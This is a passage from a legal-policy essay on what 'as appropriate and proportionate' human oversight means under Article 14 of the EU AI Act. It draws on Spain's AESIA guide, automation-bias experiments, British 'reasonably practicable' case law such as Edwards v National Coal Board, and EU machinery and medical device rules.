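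The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the case record attached to a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) nevertheless called for more openness. The request is not binding, but the case for it is strong where a standard fills in a phrase like "as appropriate and proportionate", because the committee then decides how much protection applicants get. Legislators would normally make that choice in public.

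### Spain's guide for providers

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a freely available guide to Article 14. It came from a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with the authorities' help. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as the standards and the Commission's guidelines develop. Its two running examples are a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes welfare payments.

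AESIA tells providers to build an interface that technical and non-technical overseers can use. To help overseers interpret results, it recommends moving from a general explanation to the particular case, adapting the language to the reader, and using *counterfactuals*, which state what would have to differ for the result to change. A counterfactual for the CV ranker might read: "With two more years of experience, this candidate would have ranked 40th instead of 310th." A recruiter who knows that the post needs no experience would see at once that something was wrong with the ranking.

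To counter automation bias, AESIA proposes a *forced-error mode*. The provider builds in a function that makes deliberate mistakes, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff notice them. In the insulin example, the system proposes a wrong dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. AESIA confines this mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could hurt someone.

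AESIA also distinguishes between checking an action before it takes effect (human-in-the-loop) and checking it afterwards, with a way to reverse it (human-on-the-loop). It usually recommends checking beforehand for high-risk systems, even when they handle many cases, because violations of fundamental rights can be hard to undo. The deployer chooses between the two, and the provider has to build the mechanisms that make the choice possible. In both cases, the system must record what it proposed and what the person finally decided.

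The table pairs these recommendations with the headings of the draft standard. The pairing is based on the wording of Article 14 because the draft's own table of correspondences is not public.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Related headings in prEN 18229-3 | What AESIA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Continuous monitoring measures; training material | Information on capabilities and limitations |
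| Stay aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | Forced-error mode; training |
| Interpret output | Output interpretation support | General-to-particular explanations, adapted language, counterfactuals |
| Disregard or override | Disregard; override; reverse | A person checks before or after the action |
| Intervene or stop | Safe state transition | The same, plus immediate deactivation |

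AESIA's guide quotes "as appropriate and proportionate" when it reproduces Article 14, but never explains the phrase and omits it from its summary of paragraph 4. The guide does let monitoring vary with a system's scope and potential risk. It also says that the less control a person can exercise, the more demanding the provider's other checks and governance must be. AESIA wants an immediate way to deactivate the system whatever its level of autonomy, which fits the view that every system needs some version of each ability in paragraph 4.

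AESIA's preference for prior checks is hard to apply without an account of proportionality. Suppose the employer with 400 applicants rejects 380 of them. At one minute each, a recruiter needs more than six hours to check the rejections before they go out. At four seconds each, she needs about 25 minutes and is still formally in the loop. The insulin example has a similar problem, because AESIA has a doctor validate each proposed dose, while commercial pumps that automate insulin delivery adjust it every few minutes. AESIA warns that its examples are illustrative and are not specifications, but it does not say when individual checks become disproportionate. The draft standard's category of retrospective review suggests that JTC 21 sees more use for later checks than AESIA does.

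### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission's draft classification guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, address the prior question of which systems are high-risk. Under them, a CV-ranking system remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. This exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as a program that scores applicants on their personal histories.

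Once the CV ranker is classed as high-risk, the recruiter's role affects how much oversight it needs. Under Article 14(3), a program that only recommends needs less oversight. But Article 14(4) treats automation bias as a particular concern for systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. A company therefore cannot sensibly use the recruiter's final say as a reason to do less to help her resist the ranking.

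The draft guidelines also affect how a provider can describe the context in which its product will operate. According to the European Commission, a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use given in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. A disclaimer that excludes high-risk uses does not help if the rest of the marketing promotes them. The same reasoning should apply to oversight. If a company advertises that its ranker lets one recruiter process 400 applications in a morning, it can hardly defend its interface by assuming that she will study each explanation for five minutes.

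The European Commission's page has only consultation drafts of the guidelines. The separate guidelines on the design requirements, which would be the natural place to explain "as appropriate and proportionate", have not yet appeared.

### Checklists and tests with real overseers

Authorities and providers will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, and a small company can do it without hiring a psychologist.

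A product can pass every item on a checklist while its overseers catch no errors. Adding items helps only so far, because the list has no natural end. It could cover the overseer's skills, then her working hours, then how long she has gone without a break. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. A company could easily do so by calling its arrangement "proportionate".

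In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and make the right corrections. Researchers can also compare two interfaces. An experiment measures what the Act is meant to secure, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace. Someone would also have to decide whether to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and running an experiment if the answer is still unclear.

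That is reasonable, though a checklist may be a poor way to assess some abilities. An auditor can see a stop button and press it, but can't see whether a recruiter understands a score of 0.73, and a tick beside "training provided" may look clear but be wrong. It would be better to choose the method according to the ability being assessed. Checklists are suitable for confirming that controls exist, while understanding, interpretation and resistance to automation bias need at least a small test with people.

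### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Automation bias is the hardest of these to test and to litigate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and they reject the interpretation that a warning on the login screen would be enough. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, so in their view a provider has to assess whether its measures have any effect.

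The provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The employer sets the recruiter's workload and decides whether anyone holds the recruiter responsible for mistakes. Fatigue and personality also matter. If a recruiter accepts a bad ranking at the end of a ten-hour day, the interface may have had little to do with it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that employers should share the duty to make overseers aware of the bias, through Article 26's requirements on competence, training and support.

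A rejected applicant might show that the ranker placed her 310th by mistake and that the recruiter let the ranking stand. This would not prove automation bias, because the recruiter may have read the CV and disliked it for other reasons. Psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and an experiment that re-created the recruiter's working conditions would probably cost far more than the case is worth. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and check time stamps for signs of inattention. A log showing 380 approvals at four-second intervals would be fairly persuasive evidence.

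An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. In one of their examples, a provider treats a selection process as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the best group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the process fails the provider's test. But one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law does not use the 80% threshold. An overseer who let the result stand may have been biased towards the machine, or she may have judged correctly that the numbers were too small to mean much.

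This is a serious obstacle for an applicant who wants to prove what happened in her own case, but less of one for a market surveillance authority, which can ask whether the design enables awareness in general and whether the provider ever checked. If the ranker follows a cited standard, the presumption of conformity applies, and the authority has to prove that the oversight is inadequate, with the difficulties that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. Otherwise, those difficulties fall on the provider. A standard that required only warnings and training materials would therefore protect weak designs from challenge on the point that is hardest to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would reduce that danger.

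### What experiments have found

Research so far gives little reason to trust untested oversight. The Joint Research Centre's study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) involved about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions using AI recommendations, some from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Later interviews showed that participants tended to put their companies' interests ahead of fairness, and suggested a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

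The participants did such work professionally, which makes the result hard to dismiss, and they were free to reject the recommendations. An auditor could have recorded "competent person" and "able to override" as met, and the discriminatory advice would still have gone through.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment in which 528 participants screened CVs for 16 occupations. The candidates had comparable qualifications. Participants chose candidates from all racial groups at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but when a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The comparison with unaided decisions shows that the AI's recommendations introduced a bias that participants had not shown on their own.

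Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before they screened CVs. Taking the test first could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%. Prompting people to think about bias may therefore help, but much of the problem remained. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that psychologists still disagree about how well the test predicts behaviour.

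Both experiments used particular interfaces and tasks, and a better display or more time might have changed the results, so neither shows that oversight cannot work. But they do undermine the inference that oversight is effective because the overseer is free and competent. A provider that calls a measure "effective" should be able to say what overseers achieved with it and what that result was compared with.

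### A test for the CV ranker

The company with the €400,000 display could test fairly cheaply whether written explanations would be enough. It could take a set of real rankings and plant known errors, for example by moving a well-qualified candidate down to place 310. Some recruiters would use a prototype of the display and others the written explanations. A third group would review the CVs without a ranking, to show whether the software makes recruiters' decisions better or worse.

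Such a test needs enough planted errors to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose recruiters with the display catch 80% of planted errors and those with the explanations catch 70%. With 20 planted errors in each group, that is 16 against 14, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference like this one at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need roughly 290 planted errors per group. If each recruiter sees ten, each group needs 29 recruiters, and in practice somewhat more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. At two hours each, 58 recruiters would spend 116 hours on the test, which is a real expense for a small firm but very small compared with €400,000.

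The company must also count how often recruiters change correct rankings. A recruiter who moves every low-ranked candidate up will catch all the planted errors but make the software useless. Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about such overcorrection, because a recruiter who distrusts every output can treat applicants unfairly in her own way.

A laboratory test will probably make human oversight of the product look more effective than it is in practice. Recruiters look harder when they know that somebody has planted errors, and real mistakes are likely to be rarer than those in the test. The logs that AESIA recommends can help to correct for this. If recruiters changed 15% of rankings in the test but change 0.5% at work, either the live rankings are much better or the recruiters have stopped checking them. Time stamps and a fresh review of a few dozen low-ranked CVs should show which explanation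 is right.

Even if a well-run test shows that people catch 70% of errors with the explanations and 80% with the display, the company still has to decide whether catching ten more errors in every hundred justifies the price, and an authority may disagree with its decision. Neither the public parts of the draft standard nor AESIA's guide gives a figure for how many missed errors are too many.

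## British workplace safety: "so far as is reasonably practicable"

Since the 1930s, British courts have had to decide when the cost of a safeguard justifies leaving it out. Parliament attached the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" to many safety duties in mines and factories, and injured workers and their employers then disputed what the words excused. Engineers and risk specialists prefer "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, applies the same tests to both phrases.

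### Edwards v National Coal Board

The standard definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when part of its side fell and killed him. The rock concealed a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the surrounding material, and no inspection would have found it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless they could prove that this was not reasonably practicable.

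Gilles (2002) recounts in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* that the claimant wanted the court to ignore cost altogether. The Coal Board replied that nobody could tell where a slant lay, so it would have to prop every road in every mine. The trial judge agreed with the Board, but all three appeal judges found against it.

Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may omit a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must weigh them before any accident, using what it knows or ought to know at that point.

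The Board lost because it had done almost nothing to weigh the risk against the burden of reducing it, and nobody had to prove that the timber was worth its price. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had support. The Board had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident. Lord Justice Tucker suggested that it might have helped the Board to show that it had a plan to secure the roads in order of priority and had not yet reached this one, but it offered no such evidence.

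The judges disagreed about how much of the mine the calculation should cover. Asquith thought it concerned all the Board's roads, since a slant could be anywhere. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died, which was 400 yards long and already secured for about half its length. Tucker looked mainly at the particular part of the mine but kept the owner's other obligations in view. Timbering every mine in Britain would cost far more than timbering 200 yards, but it would also protect every miner. HSE now expects companies to assess risk across the whole system first. If a measure is too expensive to apply everywhere, they must still check whether it is reasonable where the risk is unusually high or the measure unusually cheap.

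A similar death led to the opposite result five years later. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a mine roof fell because of an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that the owner had not needed to prop every roof. Lord Reid's reasons, as the UK Supreme Court later listed them, were that the danger was very rare, the props would have been a considerable expense, they would not have given anything like complete protection, and they might have made miners feel safer than they were. On the last two reasons, the case for requiring a safeguard is weaker if it works badly or makes people careless, whatever its price.

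The word "reasonably" is essential because it makes cost relevant. Gilles explains that where a British statute says only "practicable", courts have required every feasible precaution regardless of cost. EU medical device law also rejects cost arguments.

### The 1974 Act and its makers' duty

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the phrase from particular industries to almost all work. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 protects other people whom the business may endanger, such as visitors and passers-by. Breaching either section is a crime, but an injured person cannot sue for breach of these general duties. The courts had developed the test in compensation claims, but under the Act it determines criminal liability.

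Section 6 applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it will be safe when somebody is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it. They must also arrange the necessary testing and give users adequate information, which they must revise if a serious risk becomes known. Designers and manufacturers must carry out any research needed to find risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, remove or reduce them.

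The maker can pass on part of this burden to a customer who undertakes in writing to take specified steps that will make the article safe. The undertaking relieves the maker of the design duty to a reasonable extent. For example, the manufacturer of a warehouse truck might rely on a customer's written promise to fence off the truck's route, but it would still owe the customer the test results and the instructions. Unlike a provider under Article 14 of the AI Act, which can identify measures for deployers in general, the British maker needs a promise from the particular customer.

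### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove every part of the offence. But under section 40 of the 1974 Act, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did, as CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* explains. The standard of proof for the accused is the balance of probabilities, which is lower than the prosecution's "beyond reasonable doubt".

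The defendant in *Regina v Davies* argued that this violated the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. He wanted section 40 to require only that he raise some evidence, after which the prosecution would have to disprove the defence. The Court of Appeal rejected his argument in December 2002. It reasoned that people who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept its controls, and that the prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the workplace fell short of the safety standard. An employer also knows the relevant facts, such as what a guard would have cost and why it didn't fit one, while an inspector who arrives after the accident may not.

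In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), the House of Lords considered how much the prosecution must prove. A worker named Riley had died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, he was not wearing a seat belt, and nobody had trained him, given him a helmet or assessed the risks. The defendants, two companies and a director, wanted the prosecution to identify the specific things they had done wrong. The Lords held that the prosecution need only prove a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work. The employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable.

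That makes the prosecution's task fairly easy, but the risk must be real. In a passage that the UK Supreme Court later quoted, Lord Hope excluded "trivial or fanciful" risks and said that the law does not aim to eliminate all workplace risk. On the presumption of innocence, *Don't mention rights* (2008), a legal blog post, quotes him relying on an earlier ruling that no rule of thumb can justify reversing the burden of proof, so a court must examine the particular provision and its circumstances.

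The director in *Chargot* was fined £75,000 and ordered to pay £100,000 in costs. Since January 2009, courts have also been able to imprison individuals for these offences. The reasons in *Davies* still apply, but a reversed burden of proof is more worrying when a defendant who fails to discharge it may go to prison.

### Does the disproportion have to be gross?

For 60 years lawyers treated Asquith's "gross disproportion" as settled, but the UK Supreme Court made it less so in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Mrs Baker had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971, in noise averaging 85 to 90 decibels over a working day, and had lost some of her hearing. Her employer had stayed below the 90-decibel limit recommended in a 1972 government code of practice, but some workers would suffer hearing damage at lower levels, and ear protectors were fairly cheap.

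The Court of Appeal found for Mrs Baker. The Factories Act 1961 required workplaces to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable, and the court considered an official opinion that some risk was acceptable irrelevant to that requirement. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by three votes to two. The majority held that both safety and what is reasonably practicable depend on the knowledge and standards of the time. An average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, and was not liable before 1990. But two companies in a special position had understood the danger by the beginning of 1983, and were potentially liable from 1985. So an employer that follows official guidance usually has a good defence, unless it knows, or ought to know, that the guidance is out of date.

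Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, also criticised the idea that a measure's cost must at least substantially outweigh the risk. He called this an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires employers to do only what is reasonably practicable. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* concluded from the case that the disproportion need not be gross. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, reported that a speaker had passed Lord Mance's criticism on to practitioners.

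They may have made too much of Lord Mance's remark. The majority had already found the factory safe, so he did not need to decide the point and his remark does not bind other courts. Lord Dyson, whose vote the majority needed, adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark itself. Lord Kerr, dissenting, expressly kept the gross disproportion test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, updated in 2023, still uses that stricter test. A company that omits a precaution because its cost slightly exceeds its benefit might win in court with Lord Mance's argument, but an inspector would probably disagree.

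### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought even the strict British test too lenient. EU Directive 89/391 requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to the work. It allows member states to limit employers' responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided even with all due care. The British qualifier goes further because it can excuse an employer who foresaw a danger and knew how to prevent it but found the remedy far too expensive. Agence Europe's *Court accepts "reasonably practicable" qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (2007) reports the Commission's complaint that employers had an "escape clause".

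The Commission asked the Court of Justice to declare that the United Kingdom had breached Article 5(1) and (4) of the directive, and the Court dismissed the action on 14 June 2007. In *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), the Court held that Article 5(1) does not require employers to be liable without fault. The article imposes a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, according to the summary in *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, and the Commission had not shown how the British defence infringed it.

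HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) was too generous in announcing that the Court had "upheld" a key element of British law. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) attributes the result to the Commission's failure to make a clear enough argument with evidence, and suggests that the opinion of the Advocate General, who advises the Court, might keep the issue alive. The directive's recitals say that workers' safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. The judgment therefore gives little help to a company that wants to read the British test into the word "proportionate" in an EU law. The Court let a member state keep its qualifier but did not adopt gross disproportion as a rule of EU law.

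### How inspectors apply the test

HSE estimates that most of its judgements involve comparing what a company does with *relevant good practice*, meaning standards of risk control that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. Few inspectors therefore weigh risk against cost from scratch. HSE settles the standards in discussion with employers, trade unions, trade associations and safety specialists. A company that wants to use different measures has to show that they control the risk at least as well.

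Good practice in this sense can differ from what most companies do, because a whole industry may have bad habits. HSE warns companies not to assume that a universal practice is good enough. An inspector also cannot demand a method merely because the two or three most careful firms have adopted it. Good practice can also become outdated as technology improves. An older plant may not need every feature of a new one, because retrofitting can cost more and the feature may be useful for fewer years.

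When no good practice exists, for instance because the technology is new, the company must follow whatever existing practice fits and ask what more it could do. Common sense is often enough to judge whether a further measure is reasonably practicable. HSE's guide gives the example of spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees, which is obviously grossly disproportionate. The regulator looks for a formal cost-benefit analysis only when the answer is less clear, usually in high-hazard industries.

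Such an analysis can include the cost of buying, running and maintaining the measure, training people to use it, and any production lost because of it. The company must deduct any savings from these costs. It cannot argue that it is unable to afford a measure, because HSE disregards a firm's size and finances when deciding what is reasonably practicable. If several measures are reasonably practicable, the company must choose the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk, even if a less protective option is much cheaper.

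### The chemical plant, with numbers

The analysis expresses "gross" as a *disproportion factor*, the multiple of the benefit that the cost must exceed before the company can leave the measure out. With a factor of 3, a measure that brings £10,000 of safety benefit is required unless it costs more than £30,000. The factor rises with the risk. HSE reports that its nuclear division starts from figures it gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Those factors were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

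HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for another 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The benefit of removing the risk completely is the number of people harmed multiplied by the value of preventing each harm, the annual chance of an explosion, and 25 years.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit over 25 years |
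|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

The total is small for a disaster that would kill 20 people because the chance of the explosion happening over 25 years is only about 1 in 4,000. HSE multiplies the total by a factor of 10 because the consequences would be so severe, and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. A factor of 3 would lower the limit to £28,000, but the company would have to justify choosing it.

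The values date from 2003, and the page still used them after an update in July 2024, although prices and incomes had risen a good deal since 2003. Doubling each value would raise the ceiling to about £186,000. The example also leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. At the 1.5% a year that HSE allows for safety benefits, the £9,283 falls to roughly £7,700 and the ceiling to roughly £77,000.

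The chance of an explosion is much less certain than any of this. Engineers cannot observe an event that happens once in 100,000 years, so they estimate its frequency from models and from failures of individual parts. HSE notes that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Suppose a safety system for the plant costs £200,000, which is 21.5 times the benefit and a little over twice the permitted ratio. The system does not seem to be required, but if the true chance is three times the estimate, the ceiling rises to nearly £280,000 and the plant needs it. The regulator would not find the company's calculation compelling unless the company had used cautious figures from the start.

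A calculation also cannot justify poor engineering or an intolerable risk, and it cannot by itself excuse a company from following relevant good practice. If comparable plants already have the £200,000 system and the regulator recognises it as good practice, the company cannot use the calculation alone to justify going without it.

### Too vague for a crime, too expensive for a small firm?

There is no set threshold for when a disproportion is gross. According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count, and the regulator has no formula of its own. This is awkward in a criminal law, especially because the defendant has to prove the disproportion.

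Judges have disagreed even about simple cases. In *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), a worker put his hand into a machine that an engineer had left unguarded for a few minutes while testing a repair. The trial judge thought that a couple of trestles or planks would have kept people away. In the House of Lords, Lord Atkin found the trouble and expense of any other protection disproportionate for those few minutes. Gilles observes that English judges weigh such things intuitively and without numbers.

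The regulator's own examples are not entirely consistent either. HSE's guide calls it obviously proportionate to spend £1 million on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people, but this isn't obvious without the explosion's probability, which the guide doesn't give. If the explosion were as unlikely as the one at the chemical plant, preventing the deaths would be worth about £50,000 over 25 years, and even a factor of 10 would justify spending only £500,000.

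Still, most employers never have to work out what "gross" means, because they can follow recognised good practice. *Baker* shows that official guidance can protect them even if it later proves too lax. The prosecution must also prove a real risk before the defendant has to prove anything. These protections work well for familiar equipment such as ladders and circular saws, but are much weaker for a new technology, where there may be no code to follow and no experience of how often things go wrong.

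The objection about money is harder to dismiss. A large chemical company can pay engineers to estimate accident rates and show that a measure fails the test, while a small firm may have nobody who can do the calculations. HSE's reply is, in effect, that a small firm seldom needs them, because a simple comparison of costs and benefits is often enough. Inspectors also expect more rigour where the risk is greater, and they can challenge inflated costs. Even the National Coal Board, which owned the nation's mines, lost its case for lack of evidence. But where there is no good practice and the answer is close, the burden of proof favours firms that can afford to gather evidence. A small firm may then have to install a safeguard that a richer competitor with the same machine and risk can prove it does not need.

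## EU machinery and medical device law: "as far as possible"

EU laws on machinery and medical devices give manufacturers less room than British workplace law to argue that a safeguard costs too much. Both use the phrase "as far as possible", which on its face does not let manufacturers weigh cost against risk. They are also the laws most similar to the AI Act, because EU legislators gave all three the same basic structure.

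### Goals in the law, details in the standards

Under that plan, which the EU has used since the 1980s, a law sets goals called *essential requirements*, and technical standards supply the detail. For example, the law requires an emergency stop to be clearly visible and quick to reach, and a standard can specify the button's colour and size. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but it then loses the presumption of conformity and has to show by other means that its machine meets the goal.

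Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, sets the goals for machines. Most of them apply only if the machine has the relevant hazard, so a machine without a laser needs no laser protection. Where the hazard exists, the goal is mandatory. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to reach it, the manufacturer must design the machine to approach it "as far as possible".

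A manufacturer that cannot reach a goal must therefore still get as close to it as possible. Suppose no sensor can reliably detect a person who steps out from behind a stack of pallets right in front of a driverless truck. The manufacturer must still reduce the risk, for instance by making the truck slow down at blind corners.

The rule refers to the state of the art and does not mention money. Cost may still matter indirectly, because a technique that nobody can afford is unlikely to count as state of the art. The recitals of the 2006 directive also said that economic requirements should be taken into account. But the state of the art is the same for every manufacturer of a given type of machine, so a firm cannot use its own tight budget as an excuse.

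A few requirements in Annex III have softer wording. Manufacturers must reduce the vibration that reaches a driver's seat to the lowest level "reasonably possible". Control systems must withstand stresses and foreseeable malicious attacks "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". Legislators adopted this second phrase in June 2023, while they were still negotiating the AI Act, and it resembles the one that was removed from Article 14 of that Act in the final edit. It ties appropriateness to the circumstances and the risks, and does not mention the manufacturer's size. This modestly supports reading "appropriate" in Article 14 the same way.

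### When a machine may do without an emergency stop

The Machinery Regulation generally requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop. It separately requires one or more emergency stop devices. These must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, work in every operating mode, and keep the machine stopped until somebody deliberately resets them. They are a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't use an emergency stop to replace a guard.

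There are two exceptions. One covers portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand, such as drills, which another rule already requires to be safe once the operator lets go of the handles. The other covers machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. For example, a heavy rotor might take 40 seconds to run down after a normal stop, and an emergency stop would be no quicker if no brake could safely shorten that time.

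Neither exception depends on price. A manufacturer using the second must show that the device would not help, and an inspector can check part of that claim by timing how long the machine takes to stop. Both exceptions still require the ordinary stop control, so the operator can still switch off the rotor.

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, on halting a system in a safe state, is broader and vaguer than the machinery rules. It allows a stop button "or a similar procedure" and has no list of exceptions, since the negotiators dropped the one that Parliament proposed. A provider that wants a weaker stop function therefore has to rely on the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate". Based on the machinery exceptions, a good question to ask that provider is whether a better stop function would reduce the risk.

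If a program marks exam papers overnight and releases the results at noon, an instant stop at 3 a.m. would protect nobody, because no pupil would have received a mark yet. Teachers need to be able to cancel the batch before noon, which an ordinary menu command would let them do. If the program instead sent each pupil a result as soon as it had marked the paper, a faster stop would limit the damage from a fault, and the program's provider would have a much weaker case for omitting one.

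The comparison also fits the scaling reading of Article 14, because machinery law drops the emergency device where it is useless but keeps a way to stop the machine. This is only an analogy. The exceptions were already in the 2006 directive, long before the AI Act, and a provider could reply that the AI Act's legislators chose a general qualifier because they did not want to write exceptions for every kind of software.

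### Machines that act on their own

EU law also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change how they act as they learn. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep the data available for a year in case an authority asks for them. It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe. None of these duties has a qualifier like the one in Article 14.

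A driverless warehouse truck is *autonomous mobile machinery* under the Regulation. Because no supervisor could react in time, the law relies first on the truck itself. It must operate in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Separate rules on braking and stopping govern its travel, replacing the general rules on stopping, including the one on emergency stops.

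A *supervisor* oversees the truck remotely, but not all the time. Where relevant, the manufacturer must provide a supervisory function that gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the truck is doing and alerts her to dangerous situations that need her intervention. The truck must not be able to run while this function is inactive. But the supervisor can only order the truck to stop, start, or move to a safe position, and its control system must continue to perform its safety functions while it carries out those orders. If she tells the truck to start while somebody is standing in front of it, its detection system should still keep it from moving.

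This differs from the AI Act, under which an overseer must be able to override a system's output "in any particular situation". A general power to override a truck could be dangerous, because a supervisor with a camera may see less than the sensors do. A recruiter who reads an application may well notice something the CV ranker missed, and her mistakes don't physically injure anyone. The Machinery Regulation settles in advance which human powers make a truck safer, while Article 14 of the AI Act leaves much of that judgment to the provider.

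Settling things in advance can also produce odd results. The supervisor may use her controls only when she can see the truck's working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. That is sensible for starting the truck, but read literally, it would also prevent her from stopping the truck remotely when the camera fails, which is when she might want to. A careful manufacturer would make the truck stop by itself in that case, and another rule supports this by requiring that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation.

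Annex III also requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, partly by avoiding a work rate set by the machine and "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Where relevant, they must design self-evolving machines to communicate to operators what the machine is going to do and why. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no such concrete requirements for the overseer's job. A provider whose product requires a person to watch a screen for eight hours and catch one error a week would have difficulty defending it under the machinery rule, and it is hard to see why such oversight should count as effective under the AI Act.

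### What the 2026 amendments changed for machines

The AI Act's design requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission has to write matching ones into Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, says the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's design requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

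The amendment leaves the existing machinery requirements in place. Even if the Commission copies "as appropriate and proportionate" into Annex III, a truck manufacturer should not be able to use those words to drop the supervisory function, because a separate rule requires it. The phrase would matter more for abilities that machinery law hardly covers, such as staying aware of automation bias.

Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may rely on those cited under the AI Act. A machine that complies with them is presumed to meet the new AI requirements in Annex III. The draft standard on human oversight could therefore guide the design of warehouse trucks as well as software that ranks CVs.

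### Medical devices: risk against benefit

Unlike most machines, medical devices can harm the people they are meant to help. A surgeon accepts the risks of an implant because of its benefit to the patient. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), therefore requires manufacturers, in Annex I, to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio".

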